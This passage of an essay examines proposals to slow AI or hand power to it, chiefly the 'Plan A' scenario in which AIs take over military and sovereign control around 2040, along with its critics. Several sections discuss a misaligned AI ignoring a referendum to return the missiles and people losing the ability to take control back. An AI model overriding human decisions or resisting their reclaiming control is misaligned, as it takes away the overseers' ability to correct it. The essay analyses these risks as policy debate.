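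A more basic criticism is that d/acc doesn't slow the most advanced AI, and defences such as air filters won't stop a superintelligence. Buterin largely accepts this. In a follow-up in January 2025, he wrote that if superintelligence could be a few years away, people have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up the good kind. He would first make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. In case that isn't enough, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a new permission every week. Each signature would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's chips.

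This design largely answers Andreessen, because the three bodies couldn't favour anyone. However, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. That is a lot of power for an unelected body, though less dangerous than the exclusive right to use AI.

### What AI 2040 would hand over

Plan A, from AI Futures Project, is another proposal for slowing AI down without concentrating control of it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that people are more likely than not to lose control if the race continues. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. Companies have to publish all their AI research, dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project recommends this course but doesn't expect it to happen.

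Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. The two governments would let factories sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and move existing chips to data centres that both could inspect. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of these existing chips. Both governments would then raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. Other countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who followed the rules in return for a share of the benefits.

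Plan A would therefore let many more companies build advanced AI, but two governments would decide how advanced it could be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI loved the plan's push to spread AI widely, and that other critics saw its control over chips as the start of an authoritarian dystopia. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan as written, but he replies that serious problems can require real restrictions and that the plan tries to keep them small. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the restrictions would stay small. The reader expects a government that believed AI was this dangerous to take over the companies, and says it already has the legal powers to do so. Andreessen's complaint is fair here, even though the plan is intended to create the opposite of a cartel.

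Alexander thinks accelerationists should like the plan anyway, because progress under it would still be faster than they imagine. He expects a cure for cancer by 2035, and yearly payments to every citizen that rise from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. All of this depends on AIs as capable as the best human experts. They would work in guarded data centres from the mid-2030s, many of them on alignment.

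According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people would hand control to the AIs after the slowdown, once they were certain that the AIs were fully aligned. The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, reports that this would include control of infrastructure and the armed forces. In Alexander's version of the plan, the AIs would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, while humans kept the "policy layer". A president would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

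His reason is that once alignment is solved, the remaining dangers are mostly things people might do, such as breaking the agreement or starting a nuclear war. His position is a form of control successionism, limited to the decisions that matter most.

Turkey had something like these two layers for much of the twentieth century. Elected politicians set taxes and built roads, while the army regarded itself as the guardian of the constitution and removed governments in 1960 and 1980. Voters had real influence, but the generals set its limits by deciding what counted as a threat. An aligned AI might judge threats much better than the generals did, but it would still be making that decision instead of voters.

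Torres overstates what Alexander describes by saying that Plan A hands "all the power" to the AIs. But Alexander does say that the AIs would continue to "let" humans run the policy layer, and "let" is accurate because people would have no way to insist on it.

So the accelerationists' charge is accurate about this plan, but other safety advocates disagree with the plan. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Richard Ngo wants a slower handover, and so would the plan's authors if they thought they could get one. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather shut down work on superintelligence. He thinks people who rely on AIs to help with alignment will probably come to believe wrong answers. The authors sympathise with a shutdown but don't think it would last.

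### Alexander's letter to Steven Pinker

Alexander defended Plan A again in the autumn of 2026, in an argument with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, but Pinker declined and published an open letter instead. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家*, reports that Pinker said doom scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admitted that he had underestimated language models and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

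Pinker also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point pass us. He mentioned a 2017 joke paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. This answers Pinker's point about intelligence well, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would want power. Under Plan A, machines would receive power whether or not they wanted it.

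Another passage in the letter upset people. Torres quotes it. In the passage, Alexander describes two visions of the future. In one, scientists get the time they need to solve alignment, as in Plan A. In the other, governments permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, which he says would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". On 7 October, Will Solfiac posted that it was shocking how many AI safety people preferred disempowerment in an AI utopia to continuing human progress without creating anything smarter than ourselves. Torres went further and called Alexander a pro-extinctionist.

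Solfiac's reading is reasonable because the passage refers to Plan A, which mentions handing over power, though the passage itself does not. Neither text says that humans should die out.

The choice Alexander presents leaves out a ban that our grandchildren could repeal if they decided they understood alignment well enough. His better arguments for the "early grave" are about why he expects long agreements to fail. He points out on Astral Codex Ten that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that a government could use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, though this would probably take more than a decade.

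But Alexander would accept a sixty-year delay if AIs were in charge of the weapons. If they said after the handover that they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that time. He is not willing to wait that long with humans in charge of the weapons.

### Could people take the power back?

A handover that people could undo wouldn't be disempowerment, because the loss of control wouldn't be lasting. A handover that people choose can still be disempowerment if they can't undo it. In 1660 the Danish estates, which represented the nobles, clergy and townspeople, agreed under some pressure to make the crown hereditary and let King Frederick III settle the new constitution. He gave himself absolute power, and six generations of Danes lived with the result before a constitution limited the king in 1849.

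Plan A looks reversible in the 2030s, when AIs would do much of the world's work but people could still shut down the guarded data centres that ran them. The 2040 handover looks much harder to reverse.

Suppose a country gives an AI control of its missiles but keeps the right to take them back. If the president can do this with a phone call, then so can a general holding the president prisoner, and the AI no longer prevents coups. The country could instead require two referendums held five years apart, which is longer than most plotters could wait. But people would most need the missiles back if the AI were misaligned, and a misaligned AI could ignore the vote.

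Careful testing would make this less likely, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose half of all candidate AIs are misaligned, and a test passes every aligned one and catches 95 per cent of the others. About one in 21 of the AIs that pass will still be misaligned. That error rate might be acceptable, but only for a machine that people can switch off.

To be safe from such an AI, people would have to keep some power that it couldn't override, such as crews who could disarm the missiles by hand. But then the AI wouldn't have the final say, and the country would only have delegated a job to it. So the full handover in Plan A disempowers people, even if they choose it and live very well afterwards.

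A gradual handover is safer than a sudden one because people can stop halfway, but they can reverse a stage only if they keep practising the work they have given up. A country might let AI run its power grid for ten years before deciding whether to let it run the army. If the last engineers who could run the grid have retired by then, people can no longer take back control of it.

### A handover most people haven't agreed to

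Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would get to consent to one. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so even if all their citizens agreed to Plan A, about four-fifths of humanity would have no vote. Chinese citizens also couldn't vote their government out over the plan.

Torres thinks the plan's supporters haven't considered how the change from human to AI rule would happen. Torres claims that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over, and suggests that imposing it on them could lead to conflict. The claim about public opinion is exaggerated, but the available polls do suggest that most people want tight limits on such systems. Torres offers the prediction of conflict as a guess, and doesn't support any resistance beyond debate and persuasion.

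The timing makes the guess more plausible. If a government announced that an AI would take command of its armed forces on 1 January, everyone who objected would know they had until 31 December to stop it. An officer who would normally wait for the next election would have a reason to act at once, and so would a neighbouring country that didn't trust the AI. Many wars have begun because one side thought its position was about to get permanently worse.

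Supporters of Plan A have two good replies. The first is that by 2040 people would have lived for several years with very capable AIs and very large yearly payments, and many might have changed their minds. The second is that racing could also start a war. According to ITmedia, *AI 2040* warns that countries that feared a rival's superintelligence might sabotage the rival's data centres or attack before the system was ready. But the risk of war is a better argument for slowing down than for handing over the army, because an agreement between the United States and China could remove much of the pressure to race while leaving people in command.

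### Keeping AI as a tool

Brad Carson told the Worthy Successor symposium that there is "an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". According to Vox, people who agree with him still need to decide which changes to themselves they would welcome. Pope Leo has answered that we should "remain profoundly human". But people already change themselves with everything from diet to medicine, and a tool that cured deafness could also give someone unusually good hearing.

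Carson's option also has supporters inside the industry. Dean Ball described the "silent consensus" in favour of giving up human primacy, but Mowshowitz says Ball himself opposes handing the future to AIs. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a report that top AI executives are criticising a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz adds that "top AI executives" largely means OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so the criticism may be partly due to rivalry.

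Wanting AI to be a tool doesn't ensure that it will remain one, since customers may prefer an AI that gets more done by acting without instructions. Mowshowitz sees no good way to avoid a handover except not building superintelligence. People like Pinker can disagree because they don't share Alexander's expectation that machines will exceed us. If they are right, good engineering and ordinary laws may be enough to keep AI a tool without a ban or a handover.

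If they are wrong, someone has to enforce a limit. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for working on it. At first, inspectors could enforce such a law by monitoring chip factories and a limited number of very large data centres, without inspecting anyone's home. But Alexander expects that a university department's hardware may one day be enough to train a dangerous AI, and that stopping this could take measures that look authoritarian. Keeping AI as a tool might therefore require governments to watch people more closely over time.
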